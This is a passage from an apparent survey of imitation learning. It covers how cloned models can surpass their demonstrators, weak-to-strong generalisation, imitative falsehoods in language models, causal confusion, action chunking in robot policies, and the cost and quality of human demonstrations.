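A vote fails when most people make the same mistake, but a copy can still do well if the people who know the answer supply most of the data about it. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, to distinguish it from skill denoising, which is what a vote does.

A copy can outperform everyone it learned from when people write more about the subjects they know best. For example, suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field and 20% of the text about the other's, an exact copy sampled at a temperature of 1, without any vote, scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The averaging proof doesn't apply because the two people don't contribute equally in each field.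 If they did, the copy would also score 60%.

For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a copy can beat both in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here r_x(f_a) is the reward that person a earns on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that an example of x in the data came from a. The condition requires that, on balance, people contribute a larger share of the examples on questions where they are better. It is necessary but not sufficient, because no mixture can beat someone who is better than everyone else on every question.

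The researchers tested these ideas in an invented world with about 25,000 fictional entities and 54,500 facts. Simulated demonstrators, each with a mixture of true and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world, and a language model learned from the paragraphs. To test denoising, the researchers gave each of 100 demonstrators true beliefs about a random 20% of the facts and false beliefs about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% when it sampled answers at a temperature of 1.

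To test selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each demonstrator expertise in some of them. The model reached near-perfect accuracy with enough demonstrators, even when each one knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the demonstrators kept more closely to their own fields. All the settings were favourable, though. Even in the least specialised one, a demonstrator was five times as likely to include a fact from a field they fully knew as one from a field they knew nothing about.

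People who write for the public often choose subjects they know, but robot operators usually can't choose which parts of a task to demonstrate. If everyone records complete attempts at folding a shirt, an operator who is bad at sleeves contributes as many sleeve recordings as one who is good at them, and probably more footage.

### Combining what different people know

A model might also answer a question that none of its demonstrators could. In the invented world, one demonstrator may know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalisation".

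One theoretical argument for how a model can learn to answer new two-step questions relies on networks tending to learn simple solutions. A model could memorise the answer to every two-step question in its training data, or it could store the single facts and learn a general rule for linking them. Once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the complexity of the rule, storing the facts and the rule is simpler than memorising every answer, and it also works for new questions.

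In the experiment, a billion-parameter model learned the single facts almost perfectly, along with 80,000 two-step examples, each combining facts from one demonstrator's field. It scored 34% on two-step questions that crossed fields, compared with about 20% for a shortcut that ignores the start of the question and guesses the most frequent suitable answer. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%. The two-step examples outnumbered the 54,500 facts, so simplicity alone doesn't make a model link facts reliably.

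The score rose to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate answer, Galadron Abyss, first. Each step is then a question that some demonstrator could have answered, so the problem is again one of selection. Unlike real demonstrators, the ones in this experiment wrote nothing false. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, where a model acquires an ability that is not a combination of what its demonstrators knew.

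### Learning from a weaker model

All these methods pool or clean up the information in the demonstrations. A pretrained model also contains knowledge from pretraining, so it may surpass even a single demonstrator whose errors are consistent. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human. They trained this small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and used it to label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, to predict those labels, including the mistakes.

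For comparison, the researchers also trained the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling for what it can do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's score}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels were as useful as correct ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures from 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%. The students gained 3.3 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 0.46.

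Burns and colleagues found that students from the GPT-4 family nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often had a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from almost zero with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, PGR was usually only about 10%.

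Their explanation is that the labels do not have to teach the student the task. A large model may already be able to distinguish a positive film review from a negative one, and need only enough labels to identify which distinction the researchers want. If the supervisor's errors have no simple pattern, they are harder for the student to learn than the correct rule. Consistent with this, larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

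This reverses the usual goal of cloning, since a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often peaked and began to fall during the first pass through the data. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were similar in size.

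### When the student's advantage holds

Work since 2025 has made the conditions clearer. One is that the student must already have learned something relevant. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of versions of two models, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained them on labels from models with about a billion parameters. Roughly the first 15 of the 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B failed to beat the model that supplied the labels. Later versions succeeded, but their accuracy eventually levelled off, which the researchers attribute to noise in the labels. They tested only judgements of whether chatbot answers were helpful or harmless.

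It also helps if the student and the supervisor make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured how much the two models' errors overlapped before training, and found that students gained much less where the overlap was large (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation shrinks to −0.35 after adjusting for differences in accuracy between the models.

They also separated what the student already knew from what it learned from the supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model got right, students were correct 71.9% of the time, so they must have drawn on their own knowledge. On questions that only the supervisor got right, students were correct 42.2% of the time. Some of those correct answers may be luck, since two training runs of the same model can differ on borderline questions, but the result suggests that supervisors also pass on knowledge the student lacks.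 If so, the ceiling in the PGR formula is too low. In a survey of 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so future students could have less to gain from their supervisors.

The length of training and the number of labels also matter. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simplified image-recognition network and showed that, with plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows, in a mathematical setting, that even a student with exactly the teacher's capacity can beat the teacher when it sees a limited number of labels, because it lacks the information to reproduce the teacher's errors in full. With too many labels, the advantage disappears.

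A student can sometimes improve on its teacher by a large margin. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found that in one idealised network the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth can reduce the student's to a hundredth. They also identified conditions under which the student does not improve on the teacher.

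In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the student's expected gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher, and suggest that the student does better when its predictions are less spread out. Lowering the sampling temperature also makes predictions less spread out, but it does so after training instead of during it.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often lost their advantage and did worse than their supervisors when the data differed from what the models had trained on. Their remedy is to use several supervisors and learn how much weight to give each, and it ended up giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

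Most of these experiments use short labels, but demonstrations are usually longer. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), strong models learned from complete solutions written by much smaller models that had been trained to reason. The students performed far better than their teachers, and far better than they had before the training. Whether the teacher reasoned in a structured way mattered more than whether its final answers were correct, so a demonstration with the wrong answer can evidently still show a useful way of working.

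Weak teachers help less when the goal is to predict text accurately. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of pretraining, smaller teachers improved students' performance on later tasks and unfamiliar text. But every smaller teacher made the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, worse at predicting text similar to its training data.

### Deciding which labels to trust

Several newer methods close more of the gap by treating a weak teacher's label as evidence about the right answer rather than as the answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict when the weak teacher is right, and in several domains this nearly matches training on correct labels. However, the network uses the teacher's internal activity as input, which is not available when the teacher is a person.

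In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own prediction. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best match how the strong model internally groups similar texts.

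The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test, and results on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers applied the method with a PGR of 0.78 to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's own opinion, which the method depends on.

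Human demonstrators may also be harder to surpass than weak models. Burns and colleagues point out that a large language model may easily reproduce human mistakes because it has read so much human writing, while it has probably not learned to imitate the mistakes of a particular small model. They also tested tasks that people can do well, so the pretraining text already contained examples of good performance. If nobody has ever done a task well, a student has no such examples to draw on when its demonstrators are wrong.

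## Which human mistakes and habits does cloning reproduce?

Sampling from a cloned policy at low temperature can remove isolated mistakes, but not the mistakes that most demonstrators make. Some habits that work well for a person also fail when a cloned policy copies them, because the policy lacks the person's memory or view of the scene.

### Errors that most people share

Language models learn from text in which people repeat the same misconceptions. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans called the false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text "imitative falsehoods". They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, answered that it can help. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

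Larger models were generally less truthful. Imitation would produce this result, since larger models predict human text better, including the false parts. To check whether the wording of the questions was the cause, the researchers changed a few words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions.

Later training has reduced the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on this test before OpenAI trained it on human feedback, and much higher afterwards. How often current models repeat misconceptions is harder to measure. The questions and answers have been online since 2021, so newer models may have memorised them, and a high score is weak evidence about misconceptions the test doesn't cover.

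Cloning also favours common behaviour over rare behaviour. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* divides a dataset into k behaviours, where behaviour i supplies a share ρ_i of the recorded actions, and rewrites the cloning loss as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i\;\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here π_i is how people act when they demonstrate behaviour i. A behaviour that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight, however important it is. If most of the recordings show a robot arm reaching for objects and only a few show it steering around an obstacle, a network that can't fit both will tend to fit the reaching. Likewise, if most people make the same error, their demonstrations outweigh the few that avoid it.

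### Averaging two good strategies into a bad one

A policy that can produce only one path, and is trained to minimise squared error, can learn a path that no demonstrator took. Suppose a robot arm has to get past a cup, and half of the demonstrators pass 10 cm to the left of it and half pass 10 cm to the right. If the policy passes on the left, its squared error is zero for half of the recordings and 20² = 400 for the other half, an average of 200. If it heads straight for the cup, its squared error is 10² = 100 for every recording, so training favours this path.

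Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that averaging can also cause errors with a robot's joints. Several arrangements of the joints can put the hand in the same place, but the average of two of them can put it somewhere else.

A policy can avoid this by learning the whole range of actions instead of a single best guess. Many robots now use a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. Some starting numbers can lead to the left of the cup and others to the right. But Datres and colleagues show that if small changes in the starting numbers cause only small changes in the movement, some starting numbers between those for "left" and "right" will produce movements through the middle. To avoid those movements, the policy has to switch abruptly between the two strategies,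 which is harder for a network to represent.

*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that diffusion policies usually reproduce only one or some of the demonstrated strategies, even when all of them appear equally often in the data. This does no harm unless something blocks the chosen path and the robot needs an alternative.

Averaging also seems to matter less on standard robot tests than researchers had assumed. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared squared-error policies with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on 28 common tests. With the same network designs, the two performed about equally on most tasks. The flow policies were clearly better on only a few tasks, which required high precision.

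The researchers then looked for competing strategies where they should be easy to find. One task is to push a T-shaped block, and when the block is positioned symmetrically, going left is as good as going right. The flow policy's sampled actions still formed a single cluster in those positions. Replacing each sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered the success rate only from 97% to 95% on this task, and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

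In another test, Pan and colleagues removed disagreement from the tool-hanging data by collecting demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. The flow policy still outperformed the squared-error policy, 72% to 64%. The difference had been larger with the original human data, 78% to 58%, so variety in the demonstrations may explain some of the flow policy's advantage, but not all of it. Pan and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to refining an action in several steps and adding noise during training.

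Datres and colleagues also found little variety of strategy in the standard simulated tests, but they found the expected failures in a navigation task and a physical robot task that they designed to have several good solutions. The risk therefore depends on the dataset and is probably greater when many people contribute to it.

### Causal confusion

A copy can also learn to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions in the recordings very well.

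A network that has learned to brake when the dashboard brake light is on fails when it drives the car itself. If a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the network doesn't brake and the light never comes on. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, so it drives better even though it has less information.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or failed completely. In *Pong*, the extra information made predictions on held-out recordings more accurate but lowered the score in play.

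They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, in which one policy could see the car's recent path and the other could not:

| Policy | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied a lot between runs, but the policy that was worse at predicting the demonstrator did better on every driving measure.

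Adding more recordings of the same kind doesn't remove a false cue that appears in all of them. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets and kept the inputs that led to high returns. Because n inputs have 2^n subsets, too many to try, they estimated each input's contribution separately. In two of the simpler tasks, the policy recovered most of the lost performance after tens of attempts. The method needs either a reward or a demonstrator who can answer questions, and asking the demonstrator questions did not help in the Atari games.

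Newer robots have similar problems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several examples:

- A driving policy that can see its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.
- A policy that can see its recent history repeats its last action.
- General-purpose robot policies associate actions with the position of the camera and ignore the instruction they were given.

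At least one earlier analysis attributes such failures to a mismatch between the situations the demonstrator faced and those the copy faces, rather than to causal confusion. The two accounts overlap, because a false cue does harm only once the copy's own actions break the link between the cue and the right action. Each existing remedy addresses only one form of the problem, except for asking the demonstrator for more answers, which takes a lot of effort.

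### Hidden information and hidden plans

A person who frees a snagged hem outside the cameras' view acts on information that the recording leaves out. The driver in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) likewise follows a speed limit that the cloned policy can't see. Suppose two roads look identical but have limits of 50 and 80 km/h. A policy that minimises squared error might drive at 65 on both, and one that learns the whole range of speeds might pick one at random. More recordings wouldn't help the policy distinguish the roads, because they would also leave out the speed limit.

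The missing information can also be in the person's head. Lazzati and colleagues studied demonstrations in which a robot arm opens a drawer. When the gripper reached the handle, the person paused for several steps, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulled. The scene hardly changed during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has been waiting.

If the person always waits for 20 steps and then pulls, each demonstration contains 20 examples of waiting and one of pulling in what looks like the same situation. A perfect copy without memory pulls with a probability of 1/21 at each step. It waits for 20 steps on average, like the person, but it has a 5% chance of pulling immediately and a 5% chance of still waiting after 60 steps. In the drawer experiment, the copy's timing errors led it into unfamiliar situations where it performed badly.

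People often act partly on what they saw earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues could predict a person's action best from what the cameras had shown ten steps before. If people acted only on what they currently saw, the latest image would be the best predictor.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these habits matter by changing only the demonstrator. The researchers wrote a program that assembles a table leg using only the current and previous situation. Policies that copied the program did best when they took a new observation before every action, whereas those that copied people did best when they carried out actions in chunks. When the researchers gave the program human-like habits, such as pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg, chunking worked better again.

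Without chunking, the policies often failed. Some hovered over the table leg, repeatedly lining up with it but never picking it up. In a kitchen task, a robot moving towards a light switch suddenly turned and hit a knob. Each movement resembled something a person had done, but the policy had no record of which plan it was carrying out.

More demonstrations of how to recover did not stop the hovering, because the demonstrator who supplied them had the same habits. Longer memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human-like habits, policies that saw the last 12 to 20 frames and took fewer than four actions before looking again succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best policy that saw only two frames acted in chunks of six actions and succeeded 90.6% of the time.

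### Skilled and unskilled operators: robomimic

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced robomimic, a set of recordings and tests, in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. It was an influential early comparison of demonstrators with different levels of skill. Six people remotely operated simulated robot arms, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of every task. The researchers labelled two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse", based on their experience. The less skilled operators took longer to complete the tasks.

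The researchers trained separate policies on each pair's 100 demonstrations. They compared plain cloning, cloning with a recurrent network (which keeps a memory of earlier observations) and two offline RL algorithms, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and conservative Q-learning (CQL). The RL algorithms received a reward for completing the task. The two tasks were moving a can into a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg.

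| Task and operators | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, worse | 57% | 92% | 29% | 4% |
| Can, okay | 72% | 95% | 58% | 22% |
| Can, better | 83% | 99% | 62% | 21% |
| Nut, worse | 22% | 39% | 5% | 0% |
| Nut, okay | 27% | 45% | 7% | 0% |
| Nut, better | 59% | 66% | 32% | 1% |

Giving the cloned policy memory almost removed the effect of operator skill on the can task, but not on the nut task, which requires more precision. This suggests that much of the difficulty of copying the weaker operators on the can task came from their dependence on earlier events rather than from bad movements. On the nut task, adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's lowered the success rate from 59% to 47% for plain cloning but raised it from 66% to 73% for cloning with memory.

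Offline RL did worse than copying here, although it should in principle be able to separate good actions from bad ones. Mandlekar and colleagues gave it an easier test, in which one person moved the can into the bin 100 times and deliberately threw it outside 100 times. The offline RL methods BCQ and CQL succeeded in 45% and 6% of attempts, compared with 64% for plain cloning, which was trained without information about which recordings were failures.

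BCQ, one of the RL algorithms, did better than cloning on recordings of a partly trained program controlling a robot to lift a cube. It succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the best cloning method. Human recordings seem to have been harder for the RL methods of the time. These results are from 2021 and cover only a few algorithms. Researchers still use the six operators' recordings to test new offline RL methods, as in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

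Averaging may have been a problem in this dataset too. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced a policy that could represent several alternative actions with one that predicted a single action, performance on the mixed operators' data fell substantially. On a two-arm task, the success rate fell by 58% of its original value. Pan and colleagues found a much smaller effect, perhaps because their policies used newer network designs and action chunking.

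### Why do action chunks help?

Researchers disagree about why chunking helps so much. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue from theory that chunking limits compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* gives more weight to demonstrators' pauses and hidden plans.

Lazzati and colleagues propose a third reason. A chunking policy that predicts 20 actions at a time learns to predict each action from many earlier moments, and mixing these predictions may reduce their errors, much as averaging the forecasts of several models does. On robomimic's tool-hanging task, policies that chose each action from the current observation succeeded 28% of the time, those that used an observation from a fixed number of steps earlier succeeded 52%, and chunking policies succeeded 75%. A chunking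 policy used to choose one action at a time, each based on an observation from a randomly chosen earlier moment, succeeded 72% of the time.

Most of these studies used at most a few hundred demonstrations per task, so more data might have made the differences disappear. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed that limit by writing programs that imitate how people move a robot arm. The programs choose random waypoints, join them with smooth curves, vary the speed, grip and strategy, and sometimes make a mistake and recover. They can simulate up to 200,000 steps a second, so a policy can always train on new demonstrations.

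Even with this supply of data, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely at moving a single block and at a one-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Policies that carried out 25 steps (half a second) at a time worked well. So neither a shortage of data nor memorising a small dataset caused the failure.

Park and Levine then tested two explanations, the first being that a policy that makes more decisions has more chances to go wrong. But a policy that decided at every step, using an observation from zero to nine steps earlier, did nearly as well as chunking. Park and Levine conclude that compounding error may not explain the whole gap. However, Lazzati and colleagues proved that using older observations can limit compounding error as much as chunking does, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the explanation based on the number of decisions than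 against compounding error in general.

The second explanation is that people follow plans that a policy without memory has no access to. Park and Levine made their program choose a new plan at every step, so that its actions depended only on the current situation. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and it is unclear how much each contributes.

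Park and Levine gave policies the last 25 steps of history, which should help if hidden plans are part of the problem. The policies' predictions became more accurate, but their success rate fell. Overfitting was not the cause, because the training data was always new. One possible explanation is causal confusion, since a policy given its recent actions can predict well by repeating them. Another is that a longer history gives the policy more ways to end up in an unfamiliar situation. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

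In robomimic and in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, by contrast, memory improved performance. One difference is that some policies in the latter study had a separate part for older images, and the researchers randomly hid the output of the part for recent images during training so that the policy could not rely on it alone. This can't fully explain the improvement, because simpler networks also benefited from memory on two of the study's tasks.

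### When better prediction does not mean better performance

Park and Levine also trained policies on fixed datasets and found that success rates kept rising long after the policies began to overfit, meaning that their predictions on held-out recordings got worse. More data sometimes reduced performance slightly. On the single-block task, policies trained on 50,000 program-generated demonstrations did worse than policies trained on 10,000, and on a task with a drawer and a window, policies trained on 30,000 did worse than those trained on 10,000. The differences were statistically significant, and lower-quality data can't explain them because the larger datasets came from the same source as the smaller ones.

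The effect persisted in networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, which suggests that the original network was not simply too small for the larger dataset. The training loss is a poor measure of accuracy, but that was not the whole explanation either. The squared difference between predicted and recorded actions tracked success more closely, but did not explain why networks trained on the larger datasets did worse.

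Park and Levine leave open the possibility that an overfitted policy stays in familiar situations because it closely follows the most similar recording. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *Demystifying diffusion policies* that a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image closest to what the robot currently sees and repeating the movement recorded with it. If so, a cloned policy might reproduce one person's whole movement, including its pauses and detours, instead of blending many people's.

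Copying human-like movement also took very large networks. On simple tasks where the policy received the exact positions of the objects, performance kept improving up to about 500 million parameters. Flow policies need larger networks than some alternatives, but that explains only part of the improvement, because a policy that predicted movements as a sequence of tokens also improved with size.

In the final experiment, Park and Levine changed only the scale of the inputs. They multiplied the numbers that describe positions by 0.1 or 10, which leaves the information the same. The resulting policies had almost identical errors in training and on held-out recordings, but very different success rates. The researchers then let each policy attempt the Tower of Hanoi task and compared its actions with those the demonstration program would have taken in the same situations. A policy's error in these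 situations predicted its success better than its error on held-out recordings did. Park and Levine are fairly confident that success rates differed because the policies behaved differently in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

This measure is imperfect because it counts different but equally good actions as errors. In addition, the demonstrators were programs, and most of the experiments used exact positions instead of camera images, although a few tests with images gave similar results. Robomimic's results with human data support the same conclusion. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings, its success rate was at least 10% below that of the best version, and in the worst cases it never succeeded. Letting the policy attempt the task is a more informative test, but on a real robot it takes far more time than computing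 an error on recordings.

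## Is it better to collect more demonstrations or better ones?

Recording demonstrations by remote control of a robot is slow. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two people spent four eight-hour days collecting 600 demonstrations. Their 64 hours of work, including preparation, scene resets and breaks, produced 24 hours of recordings, or about 22 minutes per hour worked. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), where remote control occupied two people at a time, the yield was only about 14 minutes per hour worked. Short tasks go faster. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), each demonstration took about 48 seconds, including resets, so 150 took about two hours.

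*PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) cites a quote of $117 for an hour of such recordings in China, and $290 in North America for labour alone. Equipment is extra, and even a low-cost ALOHA station, a rig for controlling two robot arms, costs about $20,000, according to *HumanScale* (2026). The same paper estimates that all public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours. Recording that much again would cost about $2.3 million at the Chinese rate, or $5.8 million in North American labour.

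Better demonstrations are harder to get because skill takes practice. In *π0.7* (2026), Ai, Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence tested ten operators from the most experienced 2% of its robot operators. The operators had 375 hours of practice on average, but they succeeded only 80.6% of the time when they first tried to fold a shirt with a heavier, unfamiliar pair of robot arms.

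People demonstrate tasks much faster with their own hands than by controlling a robot remotely. In *RoboPaint* (2026), remote control took 2.57 times as long for picking up an object and putting it down, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder tasks such as folding clothes. But a video of human hands doesn't contain robot movements, so another program has to convert it before a robot can learn from it in the usual way.

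In simulation, by contrast, the first demonstration takes a long time and each further one takes little. The system in *DREAM* (2026) needed 36 minutes to produce its first demonstration of one task and 95 minutes for another, then a few seconds for each further one. Its total time fell below a human operator's after 73 demonstrations of the first task and 168 of the second.

In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, a language model builds a simulated copy of the task and writes a program that performs it, at an average cost of $107 per hour of recordings. That is barely cheaper than the Chinese quote, but policies trained on these recordings succeeded in 93 of 100 trials on real robots, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. With a new tablecloth and coloured light, the figures were 87 and 46. Both sets were the same size, so the difference came from what the recordings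 contained.

### What more recordings can and can't fix

More recordings bring a copy closer to its demonstrator and better recordings raise the level it is copying, so the choice depends on whether more failures come from imperfect copying or from the demonstrator's own errors. In the earlier example of a task with ten critical moments, a demonstrator who erred 2% of the time failed in 18.3% of attempts, and the copy lost another 8.0 percentage points. Because that demonstrator was inconsistent, halving the copy's loss would take about four times as many recordings and gain 4.0 points. A demonstrator who erred half as often would fail in only 9.6% of attempts, a gain of 8.7 points, and would also be easier to copy. But if the copy were losing 40 points because it had learned from only a few recordings, four times as many would gain about 20.

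Both the quality and quantity of human demonstrations matter. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) lists results for cloning with memory on robomimic's nut-fitting task. A policy trained on 200 recordings from the four less skilled operators succeeded 55% of the time, while one trained on 100 recordings from the two most skilled succeeded 66% of the time. Training on all 300 raised the success rate to 78%, so the less skilled operators' recordings still helped. Adding weaker demonstrations doesn't always help, as the slow shirt-folding demonstrations showed.

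Sometimes extra data adds almost nothing. In *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2026), Lei, Cheng and Tao trained policies for simulated walking robots on random samples from large datasets. The policies needed only 1% to 5% of the data to reach 90% of their full-dataset performance, whereas image classifiers needed at least 20% of theirs. The policies' performance levelled off at around 10,000 pairs of situation and action, although the datasets held hundreds of thousands or millions.

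Lei and colleagues' explanation is that weak policies collected most of the data, so it includes many situations that a good policy never meets. Predicting actions more accurately in those situations does little for performance. In line with this, performance levelled off more slowly on data from a strong policy. Their method for choosing a smaller dataset favours rare situations, valuable actions and the early part of each attempt, where errors do the most damage. It clearly outperformed random selection.

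These results don't mean that a company could record only 5% as many people. Lei and colleagues had replaced the recorded actions with those of a near-expert policy in all but the data from the strongest policies, so extra data added new situations but not better actions. They also sampled single moments from across the whole dataset. Because neighbouring moments in a recording are nearly identical, keeping 5% of the moments preserves far more variety than keeping 5% of the recordings would.

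Ai and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training one version of their robot policy without the 20% of the data that contained the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks that neither version had practised, such as wiping headphones with a cloth, the version without the most varied data did much worse, even though both had the same amount of data.

Varied data can also make up for missing demonstrations. The full policy's only shirt-folding demonstrations came from lighter robots, but it succeeded 80% of the time on the heavy arms. This almost exactly matched the success rate of the experienced operators, who had trouble with those arms.

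### Keeping the best recordings

The simplest way to use a dataset of mixed quality is to clone only the best part of it. This is a special case of weighted cloning, which multiplies each recorded action's contribution to the training objective by a weight w:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Filtering gives the kept recordings a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Every recording needs a score, but scoring can take little effort. Yu and colleagues, for example, used duration, which is already known from the recording.

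Filtering out whole recordings works best when quality is fairly even within each one. Otherwise, it discards good fragments and useful recoveries along with the mistakes. Ai and colleagues add that people have to redesign the filter for each task.

### Weighting by confidence

A less wasteful approach is to ask people to judge a small part of the data. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019), Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume that the data mixes the behaviour of an optimal policy with that of worse ones. A judge looks at a situation and an action and gives a confidence score r, the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy. If a share α of all pairs did, then giving each pair the weight

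$$w=\frac{r}{\alpha}$$

makes the weighted data look like the optimal policy's own. Suppose a third of the data is optimal. An action with a confidence of 0.9 then counts 2.7 times, and one with a confidence of 0.1 counts 0.3 times.

Wu and colleagues had scores for only 20% of the data. Their first method trains a classifier to predict the remaining scores, treating a pair with score r as r parts optimal and 1 − r parts flawed. Part of the classifier's loss doesn't depend on r, so the unscored pairs help to estimate that part more precisely.

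The method then uses the weights in adversarial imitation instead of cloning. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the weighted demonstrations. The policy attempts the task and receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as a demonstration.

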